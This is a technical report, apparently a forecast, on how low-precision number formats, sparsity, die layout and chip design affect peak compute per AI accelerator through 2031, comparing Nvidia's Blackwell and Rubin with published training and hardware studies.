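The largest value in E2M1 is only 12 times the smallest positive one, and the numbers in a neural network span a far wider range. Block scaling solves much of this problem by giving each small group of values its own scaling factor. In MXFP4, a standard from the industry group Open Compute Project, 32 values share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 values share an 8-bit scale in E4M3, which can also fall between powers of two. NVFP4 also applies a 32-bit scale to the whole matrix.

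Suppose the largest value in a block is 7.5. NVFP4 can use a scale of 7.5 ÷ 6 = 1.25, so the largest value becomes exactly 6. MXFP4 has to use a power of two, and the next one above 1.25 is 2. The chip divides each value by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest E2M1 value and later multiplies it by the scale.

| Original value | Divided by 1.25 | Rounded | Result in NVFP4 | Result in MXFP4 |
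|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 2.6 | 2.08 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| −1.3 | −1.04 | −1 | −1.25 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each block's scale also takes up space. A block of 16 values in NVFP4 needs 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per value, and MXFP4 needs 4.25 bits per value. NVFP4 therefore shrinks 16-bit data by a factor of about 3.6 instead of 4.

Meta's *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) measured the effect of each difference between NVFP4 and MXFP4. Smaller blocks reduced the share of activations (the intermediate results inside a network) that round to zero from 20% to 13%, and cut rounding noise by about a fifth. The finer scale cut the noise by at least half but made the Tensor Core about 13% larger, while the smaller blocks added only 2%.

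### Why fewer bits gave more FLOP/s

Binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper, which multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. A multiplier for two n-bit numbers therefore needs roughly n² logic gates and adders, as *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit* (2021) explains. In floating point, the chip multiplies only the mantissas, including the leading digit, and adds the exponents.

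The table compares this count with the energy use of an arithmetic unit from *TransDot* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026). The unit is designed for a 12-nanometre process and handles all four formats with largely the same circuits.

| Format | Mantissa digits | Digit pairs to multiply | Energy per operation | Operations per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 3.75 pJ | 2 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 1.80 pJ | 4 |
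| FP8 | 4 | 16 | 0.84 pJ | 8 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 | 0.41 pJ | 16 |

Speed doubles each time the numbers are halved in length, because the unit and the wires and memory that supply it handle a fixed number of bits per cycle. The multiplier shrinks by much more than half, so fitting the extra multipliers is rarely the main difficulty. Energy falls only by about half, because the unit also has to align, add and round the results.

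### Why the savings shrink near 4 bits

#### Adding up the products

A matrix multiplication adds hundreds or thousands of products to each running total. The total needs more bits than the inputs so that it doesn't overflow or lose small contributions. The accumulator, the circuit that holds and updates the total, grows only in proportion to its number of bits. The multiplier is larger than the accumulator when inputs are 16 bits, but the accumulator is about as large when they are 4 bits.

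*Learning from Students* compared circuits designed for a 28-nanometre process, with accumulators wide enough to add 256 products without error. For E2M1, the multiplier took 80 square micrometres and the accumulator 91. Even if the multiplier took no area, only 1.9 times as many units would fit in the same space.

The accumulator takes up a larger share of the circuit's power and area when the numbers being multiplied have fewer bits. *WrapNet* (2020) tested a circuit that multiplies 3-bit numbers by 1-bit numbers and adds the results in 32 bits. According to *A2Q+* (2024), the accumulator used almost 75% of the power and 90% of the area. Switching to an 8-bit accumulator made the whole circuit five times smaller, but narrower accumulators are much more likely to overflow.

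Narrower accumulators could still save some area and energy. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) estimated that 12-bit accumulators would need 63% fewer gates than 32-bit ones. *MIAO* (2026) shortened the accumulator's mantissa from 7 bits to 5 in an array for 8-bit numbers, saving 13% of the area and 14% of the energy.

#### Scales and data movement

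The overhead of block scaling doesn't fall when the values get shorter. Hardware can add up the products in a block before applying the scale, as *Cruella* (2026) describes, but it still has to store and process the scale. With an 8-bit scale for every 16 values, 4-bit values would take up 4.5 bits each, 2-bit values 2.5 and 1-bit values 1.5. Going from 4-bit to 1-bit values would therefore cut data traffic threefold instead of fourfold. Larger blocks would reduce this overhead but increase rounding error.

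Arithmetic also takes up only part of the chip. In one of Google's TPUs, the multipliers and accumulators occupied 36% of the die and used 52% of the power, according to *Exploring the Performance Improvement of Tensor Processing Engines* (2025). Halving their area would free 18% of the die.

### How well does 4-bit training work?

Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates gradients that indicate how to change each parameter. Rounding affects both passes, and small errors that are always in the same direction can build up over a long training run.

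Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) used four methods to control these errors:

- Stochastic rounding rounds gradients up or down at random. A value of 2.25 becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 once, so the average is right.
- Random Hadamard transforms mix groups of 16 values, so that one unusually large value spreads over the whole group.
- Square blocks of 16 × 16 weights share a scale, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.
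- About 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, stays in higher precision.

With these methods, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, was less than 1% higher for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher by the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model was about three points worse at coding, which Nvidia suspects was partly noise in the tests.

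In "4-bit training", some numbers still have more than 4 bits. The optimiser's main copy of the weights had 32 bits per weight, and the attention calculations and some other parts also stayed in higher precision.

#### Larger and later runs

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run, also by Nvidia. The model has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and trained on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much 4-bit arithmetic increased the loss, Nvidia copied the model at three points in training, trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens in BF16, and found an average loss gap below 0.4% between the copies and the 4-bit run. This is only an approximation, because a model trained in BF16 from the beginning might have done better.

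*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on two models and combined the best parts of each method. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found, at a much smaller scale, that rounding only in the forward pass raised the loss by 0.9% to 1.2%, while rounding only in the backward pass raised it by 0.3% to 0.7%.

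| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | Slightly over 1.5% at the end |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | BF16, in short test runs | Under 0.4% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |
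| Kim and colleagues, best 4-bit method | 0.43 billion | 12.8 billion | BF16 | 1.07% |

Other work from 2026 also narrows the gap. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, reduced the gap from 0.94% with Nvidia's original method to 0.59%. However, short training runs are weak evidence, because Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens and that weaker methods often looked better at first. The runs in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026), for example, used at most 100 billion tokens.

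#### The layers that still need more bits

So far, large models fail to train when every layer uses 4 bits. Nvidia reported this in a 2025 study, and when Agrusa and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way with their best method, it became unstable after 300 billion tokens.

The exceptions can cost a lot of speed. Suppose 15% of a model's arithmetic stays at 16 bits on Rubin, whose 4-bit peak is 8.75 times its 16-bit peak:

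speed-up over 16 bits = 1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 8.75) = 4.0

This mixture would be slower than training entirely in 8 bits, which would give a speed-up of 4.4. If the remaining 15% used 8 bits instead, the speed-up would be 7.6. Nvidia's study suggests either BF16 or 8 bits for the sensitive layers, and on Rubin, whether 4-bit training is worthwhile depends on that choice.

#### Which leading models use it?

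Nemotron 3 Ultra and its smaller relative, Nemotron 3 Super, are the clearest examples of large models trained in 4 bits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trains in 8 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the company rounds many of the model's weights to 4 bits late in training so that the model can adapt to the rounding. It then converts them back to 8 bits for the training arithmetic, which saves memory but doesn't use the chip's faster 4-bit arithmetic. Meta trained its older Llama 3 models in BF16. Less is known about closed models because their developers rarely publish these details.

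### Inference needs fewer bits than training

Inference, which means running a finished model, tolerates rounding better than training does because it computes no gradients and its errors don't change the weights. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit (BF16) and 4-bit (NVFP4) versions of a model on 13 tests. The 4-bit version scored 0.15 percentage points lower on average. Both versions solved 52.2% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, but on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the 4-bit version scored 22.1% and the 16-bit version 24.4%. The 4-bit version scored higher on some tests, so part of the variation is noise.

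Some 4-bit models store only their weights in 4 bits. This reduces memory use and data traffic, which often limit inference speed, but Nvidia's 4-bit Tensor Core arithmetic needs both the weights and the activations in 4 bits. Rounding the activations as well reduces accuracy further. In *Learning from Students*, the older model Llama 2 7B lost 0.85% of its average accuracy with 4-bit weights and 2.7% with 4-bit weights and activations.

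*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding a finished model does more damage the more training data the model had per parameter. Past a certain point, more training can make the rounded model worse. Developers can reduce this problem by simulating the rounding during training, as DeepSeek did.

### What is the best precision for training?

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. Kumar and colleagues extended them to precision using 465 training runs. They treated a low-precision model as if it had fewer parameters:

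loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and P is the number of bits. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The factor is cubed because weights, activations and stored attention data each reduce the effective size by that factor.

The authors assumed that training cost is proportional to N × D × P. For a fixed cost, the best precision is then the one that maximizes N_eff × D, labeled "useful compute" in the table. The table uses γ = 3.9, an illustrative value that puts the optimum at 7.4 bits.

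| Bits | Effective parameters as a share of actual ones | Useful compute for the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.0× |
| 8 | 66% | 1.4× |
| 4 | 26% | 1.1× |
| 2 | 6% | 0.5× |
| 1 | 1% | 0.2× |

Kumar and colleagues estimated that the optimal precision for training is 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. They warned that training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large.

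#### Later corrections

The exact optimum was uncertain. The formula was fitted to models with at most 220 million parameters, which used integers and rounded only in the forward pass. In the original paper's checks, floating-point formats did better than the formula predicted, most visibly at 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) also found large deviations from the formula at low precision and concluded that it should account separately for exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size.

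Kim and colleagues corrected a different assumption. In the 2024 formula, a larger model can always make up for low precision, but some rounding errors never go away. Suppose the best value for a weight is 0.25 and the format allows only whole numbers. In their example, the rounded weight keeps cycling through 1, 0, 0, 0 and never settles at 0, the best value available. Their formula therefore adds two fixed errors, one for each pass:

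loss = (A × (ρ_N × N)^(−α) + B × (ρ_D × D)^(−β))^γ + ε_forward + ε_backward + E

Here ρ_N and ρ_D reduce the effective model size and amount of data, and γ is a different constant from the one above. In tests on larger models or longer runs than those used for fitting, this formula's predictions had a squared error 1.6 to 11 times smaller than those of the best earlier formula.

The best precision rises with the training budget, because the fixed errors from low precision make up more of the remaining loss as a model improves. If 4-bit arithmetic is 3 times as fast as BF16 and 8-bit arithmetic is 1.8 times as fast, Kim and colleagues predict that 8 bits becomes better in both the forward and backward passes at a budget equivalent to about 5 × 10²² BF16 operations.

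Nvidia's results for Nemotron 3 Ultra are hard to reconcile with that prediction. Training the model took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴ after dividing by the same threefold speed-up. That is about 40 times the predicted switching point, yet Nvidia measured a smaller loss gap than in its smaller models. Even a small gap could outweigh the benefit of the extra speed, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in promoting 4-bit training. But the prediction also extrapolates far beyond its data, since the largest run behind it used only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. It isn't yet clear whether 4 or 8 bits is better for the largest models.

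### Can models work below 4 bits?

Each bit removed from an integer format roughly doubles the rounding error, according to Chen and colleagues. *Learning from Students* reports that accuracy drops sharply when weights are simply rounded to 3 bits. The small language model OPT-1B correctly predicted the last word of 58% of test passages at full precision and 56% with 4-bit floating-point weights, but only 24% with 3-bit floating-point weights and 1% with 3-bit integers. Choosing the eight values a 3-bit format can represent to match the typical distribution of weights raised the 3-bit result to 47%.

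Training a model for low precision from the start works better than rounding its numbers afterwards. Researchers have trained models with binary weights, which have two possible values, and with ternary weights, which can be −1, 0 or 1. A ternary weight holds log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. To multiply a number by a ternary weight, the chip only has to add the number, subtract it or skip it.

*Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) fitted separate loss formulas for weights of 1, 2, 4 and 6 bits. The 1-bit formula matched the measured losses to within 0.7% on average, so even 1-bit models behave predictably, though not necessarily as well as models with more bits per weight. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) models a network's effective size as falling with each bit removed.

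These methods mostly use fewer bits for the weights than for the activations. Kumar and colleagues point out that rounding only the weights saves no arithmetic during training, because current chips still multiply in the higher precision. Such models are therefore evidence that inference can be made more efficient, but they provide little evidence about whether a 2-bit Tensor Core could train a large model.

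#### Hardware

Chipmakers have not yet made much use of this research. NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin list no format below 4 bits. *Decode Late, Multiply Once* (2026) proposes a circuit for weights of 1 to 4 bits that adds up all the activations with the same weight value, then multiplies each sum once. With 2-bit weights, 1,024 multiplications become four. But if the activations have 16 bits, each sum can need 26 bits, and storing the sums takes up most of the circuit, so addition again uses most of the hardware once nearly all the multiplications are gone.

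### How many doublings are left?

Going from 4 bits to 1 would give at most a factor of four, and the real gain would probably be smaller. In the 28-nanometre designs described above, each bit of accumulator took about 5.3 square micrometres. Adding 256 products of 1-bit numbers takes a 10-bit accumulator, or about 53 square micrometres, compared with 170 for a complete 4-bit unit. About 3.2 times as many units would fit in the same area, before counting the circuits for scaling. If the accumulator stayed as wide as it is for 4-bit numbers, the gain would be at most 1.9 times. A 1-bit model would also need more parameters to reach the same quality, which would offset some or all of the extra speed.

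A multiplier needs at least one bit per input, because an input with only one possible value carries no information. Compression can reduce the average storage per weight below one bit, but it doesn't change this minimum. Models with every layer in 4 bits are unstable because of current training methods, which have improved within a year, rather than because of a similar information limit. Accumulator size would remain a hardware trade-off even if 2-bit training worked perfectly.

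That trade-off makes a quick move to 2 bits unlikely. Chipmakers would have to give chip space to a format that no one has shown can train a large model, in return for less than twice the compute. With Rubin, Nvidia instead added more 4-bit and 8-bit hardware. A forecast to 2031 should therefore assume no gain from shorter formats in its central case, and at most one doubling in its high case. That doubling would add about 15% a year for five years, with no further growth afterward.

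## How much can chip design add when transistors improve slowly?

Nvidia gets no more 16-bit operations per second from each transistor on Rubin than it did on the H100 in 2022, but it gets twice as many 8-bit operations. Designers can still raise peak compute without smaller transistors, mostly by replacing other circuits with low-precision arithmetic units. Many of these changes can be made only once. If the manufacturing process, power and number format stay the same, better design might add about a third more compute over the next five years.

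### Larger matrix instructions

A processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction before it does any arithmetic. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025) puts this energy at about 30 picojoules on a GPU, compared with 1.5 for a 16-bit multiply-add. If a GPU did only one multiply-add per instruction, fetching and decoding would therefore take about 95% of the combined energy.

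Tensor Cores spread the energy overhead of each instruction over many operations. An 8×8×4 instruction, for example, multiplies an 8×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix, which takes 256 multiply-adds. The table uses assumed values of 30 picojoules per instruction and 1.5 picojoules per multiply-add. Actual values vary with the chip and the instruction.

| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Share of energy spent on the instruction |
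|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 95% |
| V100, 8×8×4 | 256 | 7% |
| A100, 16×8×16 | 2,048 | 1% |
| H100, up to 64×256×16 | 262,144 | 0.01% |

Nvidia had made almost all of this saving by 2020. Later designs mainly reduced the overhead of moving data. For instance, the H100's Tensor Cores can read their inputs directly from an SM's shared memory instead of from registers, and Blackwell added a separate memory for the Tensor Cores' results.

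Larger grids of multipliers also reuse data more. Patel and colleagues believe that Nvidia went from 32×32 grids in Hopper to 64×64 in Blackwell, while Google's TPUs use 256×256. But larger grids can leave more of their columns unused. A matrix 300 columns wide fills 94% of the columns over five passes through a 64-column grid, but only 59% over two passes through a 256-column grid. Large grids also make manufacturing defects more costly. When units are small, Nvidia can switch off a faulty one and sell the rest of the chip.

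For Rubin, Nvidia instead doubled the number of products that the Tensor Cores add up per cycle for each result, but only for 4-bit and 8-bit formats. In Nvidia's example, a matrix multiplication that takes four steps on Blackwell takes two on Rubin. This suits large models that run on many GPUs, because each GPU calculates a small part of the result but still has to add up many products for each value.

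### Blackwell Ultra's one-time swap

Blackwell Ultra shows how much a company can gain by changing what the transistors do. Nvidia used the same manufacturing process as for Blackwell, but gave up most of the 64-bit throughput and raised peak dense 4-bit throughput by half. The 4-bit rate is therefore three times the 8-bit rate, instead of the usual two times.

Nvidia can't gain much more 4-bit compute by removing 64-bit hardware. Based on its published figures, 64-bit throughput has already fallen from 40 teraFLOP/s per GPU to about 1.4, a cut of 97%. If removing the last 1.4 teraFLOP/s freed space at the same rate, it would add only about 0.2 petaFLOP/s of 4-bit compute, or 1%.

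Rubin restored most of the 64-bit compute, so Nvidia could make the same swap in a later version, but it would only be removing circuits it had put back.

The swap also needed more power, and Nvidia raised the chip's power limit by 17%. Peak throughput with sparsity stayed at 20 petaFLOP/s, so Nvidia may also have let dense operations use some capacity that was previously available only in sparse mode.

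#### Why matrix units can't take the whole die

Neural networks also need operations that Tensor Cores don't perform. A language model's attention layers score how relevant earlier words are to each other, and a step called softmax turns these scores into proportions. Softmax requires many exponentials, which separate circuits calculate.

According to Patel and colleagues, at 8 bits a Hopper GPU takes about 1,536 cycles for the matrix multiplication in part of an attention computation and another 1,536 for softmax. If the two steps ran one after the other, doubling the speed of the Tensor Cores would cut the total from 3,072 cycles to 2,304, making the work only 1.33 times as fast. Programmers can overlap the steps, but never perfectly.

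Nvidia doubled the rate at which its chips compute exponentials in Blackwell Ultra, and doubled it again for 16-bit numbers in Rubin. The circuits that do this take up space that could otherwise hold more multipliers, and they don't raise the chip's advertised peak throughput.

### Moving input and output to separate dies

An accelerator needs circuits that send data to other chips at high speed. Blackwell has these circuits on its compute dies, alongside the arithmetic circuits, while Rubin has them on two small dies at opposite ends of the package. Chu and colleagues report that one of these small dies has 36 links for communicating with other GPUs and the other connects to the Vera processor.

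Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that moving some circuits to separate dies could free 20% to 30% of the area of the compute dies. The remaining circuits could then take up 25% to 43% more area, even on the same process. Rubin has 40% more SMs than Blackwell, but its process also has denser logic, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the separate dies.

This step is also hard to repeat. The largest remaining block that could move off Rubin's compute dies is the circuitry that communicates with HBM, which takes up about 16% of their area by the SemiAnalysis estimate in the section on packaging. Moving all of it would let everything else on those dies grow by 19%, but would leave little input-output circuitry to move later. The separate dies also add silicon to the package, so part of the gain comes from using more silicon instead of using it better.

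### Skipping zeros

#### Two zeros in every four values

A chip has to find the zeros before it can skip multiplying by them. Finding them in arbitrary places takes extra circuitry, so Nvidia's hardware requires a fixed pattern, called 2:4 structured sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero.

Suppose four weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −1.2. The developer sets the two smallest in magnitude to zero, and the chip stores only the other two and their positions. The chip then selects the two matching inputs and does two multiplications instead of four, which can double arithmetic speed. With 4-bit values, the memory needed for the weights falls by only a quarter, from 16 bits to 12, because each stored position takes 2 bits.

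Nvidia introduced support for 2:4 sparsity in weights, where two of every four values are zero, with the A100 in 2020. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) says that nobody used it because developers had to remove half the weights and retrain the model. Chu and colleagues add that forcing half the values to zero hurt accuracy, especially at low precision. AMD's MI355X doesn't support the pattern in its newer low-precision formats, which saves die area.

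#### Rubin's adaptive compression

Rubin applies the pattern to activations while the model runs, so developers don't have to retrain. In attention, the chip calculates all the relevance scores, then keeps two of every four and runs softmax on those. It uses the results in a second matrix multiplication, which runs at double speed. It can treat other activations similarly.

Accounts differ on whether this loses information. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues described hardware that removes only true zeros. In July, Ibarra and colleagues gave more technical detail and said that the chip zeroes two values in each group of four. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) also describes it as skipping near-zero values. The later accounts are more convincing. If they are right, accuracy depends on how much the discarded values matter.

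Nvidia gives Rubin's 4-bit peak as 35 petaFLOP/s for training and 50 for inference with adaptive compression. Doubling the speed of all the arithmetic would give 70. A workload in which 60% of the multiplications ran at double speed would average exactly 50:

35 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 2) = 50 petaFLOP/s

#### How much do real workloads gain?

Nvidia says that sparsity makes softmax and the second multiplication in attention about twice as fast. If these steps and the first multiplication each take a third of the time, attention as a whole runs 1.5 times as fast. If attention takes 40% of a model's running time, the whole model runs only 15% faster, unless its other layers use sparsity too.

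Public test results don't yet isolate the effect of the sparse mode. The cloud company CoreWeave published results for an early Rubin rack in July, but Ibarra and colleagues think these tests didn't use the mode, which operators turn on with a software setting. In August, Nvidia showed sparse models matching dense ones on several accuracy tests and said that most models need no changes, according to ServeTheHome. Because these are Nvidia's own tests and earlier versions of sparsity failed in practice, 35 petaFLOP/s is still the better figure for comparing generations.

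Performance on real workloads can still improve more than peak FLOP/s. Rubin's peak dense 4-bit FLOP/s per watt is about 1.4 times Blackwell Ultra's at full power. In the comparison by Ibarra and colleagues, Rubin produced about twice as much text per megawatt when serving each user at up to 100 tokens per second, and about four times as much at around 200. Text generation depends heavily on memory bandwidth, which rose much more than peak compute per watt. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports even larger gains on coding agents, but it compares whole systems, including their networks and software.

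Rubin also has a new mode that stores weights as 3-bit codes. Each code selects one of eight 8-bit values from a table shared by 512 weights, so a weight takes 3.125 bits on average. The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would fit in the memory of four Rubin packages, compared with six using NVFP4. The arithmetic still runs at the 8-bit rate, so the mode reduces memory traffic but doesn't raise peak compute.

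### The accelerator wall

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) argues that specialised chips still depend heavily on improvements in transistors. Designers can arrange a given calculation on a fixed amount of hardware in only a limited number of ways. Once they have found the good ones, further progress has to come from more or better transistors.

To test this, the authors separated two sources of progress:

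specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain from better physical hardware

"The Accelerator Wall" (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) measures the return from chip design by dividing a new chip's total gain over an older one by the gain expected from better hardware alone. It estimates the hardware gain from transistor counts, transistor speed and power limits, using the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. A return of 1 means that the new chip uses its hardware no better than the old one did.

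| Task | Total gain | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on custom chips, per unit of area | 510× | 1.7× |
| Computer games on GPUs, over six years | 4–6× | 0.95–1.4× |
| Video decoding on custom chips | Up to 64× | Below 1× for the fastest chips |
| Image recognition on reprogrammable chips | 9–24× | Up to 6× |

Bitcoin mining supports the argument well because every miner computes the same fixed function. Moving from ordinary processors to custom chips brought an enormous gain, but nearly all later progress came from newer manufacturing processes. Neural networks were the exception, probably because the field was young. Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote on the blog Computer Architecture Today that returns in deep learning were still improving, but that optimisation gains don't recur and would shrink as the field matured.

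#### What has happened since 2019?

The forecast was wrong about when physical progress would end. Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last manufacturing process and that a graphics GPU would use 345 watts. Rubin is made on a 3-nanometre process, has two full-size dies and uses up to 2,300 watts. But this error doesn't refute their argument about design, which concerns how well engineers use the hardware they have.

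Dividing peak throughput by transistor count gives a simple version of their test.

| Thousands of operations per second per transistor | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 12.4 | 25 | |
| Blackwell | 12.0 | 24 | 48 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 12.0 | 24 | 72 |
| Rubin | 11.9 | 52 | 104 |

16-bit throughput per transistor has been flat since 2022, which is consistent with the accelerator wall. Rubin does about a fifth fewer 16-bit operations per transistor in each clock cycle than Blackwell, partly because Nvidia used transistors for other things, including memory circuits and wider low-precision units. Rubin's faster clock makes up the difference.

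At 8 bits, throughput per transistor more than doubled from Blackwell to Rubin. The faster clock contributed a factor of about 1.25 and design a factor of 1.7. The design gain was possible because AI developers could now train models with fewer bits. Chips that did most of their arithmetic at 16 bits no longer suited that work well, so designers could optimise for lower precision.

The task AI chips are designed for has changed a lot since Google's first TPU, which multiplied 8-bit integers. Fuchs and Wentzlaff used that chip as their main example of specialisation, with up to 80 times the energy efficiency of ordinary processors on neural networks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second for Rubin, 1.4% of Rubin's rate for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

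The wall therefore limits gains on a fixed task, and AI has not been a fixed task. But changes in number format have created the most new room for design gains, and there is little to gain below 4 bits, as the previous section explained. A new kind of model that needs a different mix of operations could create more room, though it could also be less suited to existing chips.

#### Chips for one kind of work

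Recent examples suggest that GPUs do not waste much of their silicon on flexibility. If they did, a more specialised chip should have a much higher peak, but Google's Ironwood TPU, announced in 2025, has an 8-bit peak of about 4.6 petaFLOP/s, slightly below Blackwell's 5.

Nvidia designed Rubin CPX only for the phase of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. This phase needs a lot of arithmetic but little memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues give its single die a dense 4-bit peak of 20 petaFLOP/s, 14% more than the 17.5 for each die of the final Rubin. They think Nvidia made room by removing higher-precision units, as it did in Blackwell Ultra. CPX's main advantage was its lower cost, because it needed no advanced packaging and used memory that cost less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. By early 2026, Nvidia was exploring versions with HBM because other memory had become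 more expensive.

The Groq 3 LPU, which Nvidia sells alongside Rubin, is specialised for fast text generation and leaves the attention layers to GPUs. SemiAnalysis describes its layout as very similar to that of Groq's first chip. These designs can make particular tasks faster or cheaper, but they provide little evidence that specialisation could again multiply the peak compute of a full-size die.

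### Can AI design better chips?

AI tools can already improve parts of a chip, but the published gains are small. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a system in which language models propose changes to code and automatic tests select the best ones. The system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Google's ordinary design software also found that saving at a later stage, so the AI found it earlier but did not make the final circuit smaller.

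The same system sped up some of the software that multiplies matrices on existing chips by an average of 23%, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by about 1%. The faster software uses more of a chip's peak compute but doesn't raise that peak.

Better design tools may find arrangements that human engineers have missed, but those arrangements still have to work within the same transistor and power limits. The tools may help more by shortening the time between design revisions. If a revision adds 30% to peak compute, making one every year instead of every two years raises annual growth from 14% to 30%, until engineers run out of revisions that add that much. Faster design doesn't bring new manufacturing processes any sooner, and TSMC plans to introduce a new process for AI chips just once every two years.

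### How much headroom is left?

The share of a chip's area and power that already goes to arithmetic limits how much a designer can gain by cutting everything else. In the TPU from the previous section, multipliers and accumulators took up 36% of the die and 52% of the power. The table shows how much arithmetic could grow within the same area or power if designers reduced the rest.

| | Within the same area | Within the same power |
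|---|---|---|
| Halve everything except arithmetic | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| Remove everything except arithmetic | 2.8× | 1.9× |

The bottom row is impossible in practice, because arithmetic circuits need data. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han) notes that memory typically dominates both the area and the power of specialised chips. On-chip memory has also almost stopped shrinking. Even halving the rest is ambitious, and it would multiply compute by about 1.3 at constant power, or 6% a year over five years.

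GPUs may have more room for design improvements than this TPU. Ho and colleagues calculated that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs. However, many of the other transistors hold or move data. Nvidia gained only 14% per die with CPX, even after dropping HBM and fast links to other GPUs.

Nvidia could add more 4-bit compute by shrinking the 16-bit units, much as it shrank the 64-bit units in Blackwell Ultra. Another one-time gain of 50%, combined with the 1.3-fold gain from other savings, would roughly double 4-bit compute over five years, or about 15% a year. That assumes the chip has enough power for the extra units. 4-bit training also still keeps some layers at higher precision, and if those layers ran at 16 bits, slower 16-bit arithmetic would cancel part of the gain.

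## Are past growth rates a sound guide to how fast a chip cap loosens?

Plausible gains in density, silicon, design, precision and power would together raise compute per accelerator by about 29% a year from 2026 to 2031. Published historical rates are all higher, from 36% to 138%. The 29% estimate depends mostly on how many dies manufacturers put in each package, and a cap on accelerators would encourage them to put in more. A historical rate can therefore overstate or understate how fast a cap loosens.

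### The case for extrapolating

Compute per accelerator kept growing after voltages stopped falling, after dies reached the reticle limit and after memory cells stopped shrinking, because engineers found another source of growth each time. In 2016, few forecasters could have listed Tensor Cores, 4-bit training and two-die packages as the next steps. Extrapolating the trend would have allowed for such steps without identifying them. A forecast built only from known methods tends to be too low because it leaves them out.

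The older data also show no clear slowdown. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) covers 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The researchers fitted both steady exponential growth and curves that bend to the changes over time in features such as core count and transistor size. None of the bending curves fitted noticeably better.

### The case against

Much of the past growth came from three large steps. Measured in each chip's fastest dense format, peak throughput rose about 1,840-fold from the P100 in 2016 to Rubin in 2026, or 112% a year. The V100, which introduced Tensor Cores, was 6.6 times as fast as the P100. Blackwell's second die added a factor of 2, and going from 16 to 4 bits raises throughput 8.75-fold on Rubin. Together, these steps account for a factor of 115. Everything else contributed a factor of 16, or 32% a year, and needed more than seven times as much power.

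None of the three steps is easy to repeat. Number formats have few bits left to cut, each doubling of silicon takes twice as many extra dies as the last, and no successor to Tensor Cores is in sight. Steady trends in computing have also ended before. Processor clock rates, for example, climbed for decades but have risen only slightly since the mid-2000s.

*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* makes a different objection. Extrapolation was reasonable while GPUs dominated and improved predictably. Now wafer-sized processors, SRAM-based designs and chips hard-wired for one model are developing alongside GPUs, each with its own bottleneck. This variety is a reason for wider error bars but not for a lower forecast, since any of these designs might improve faster than GPUs did.

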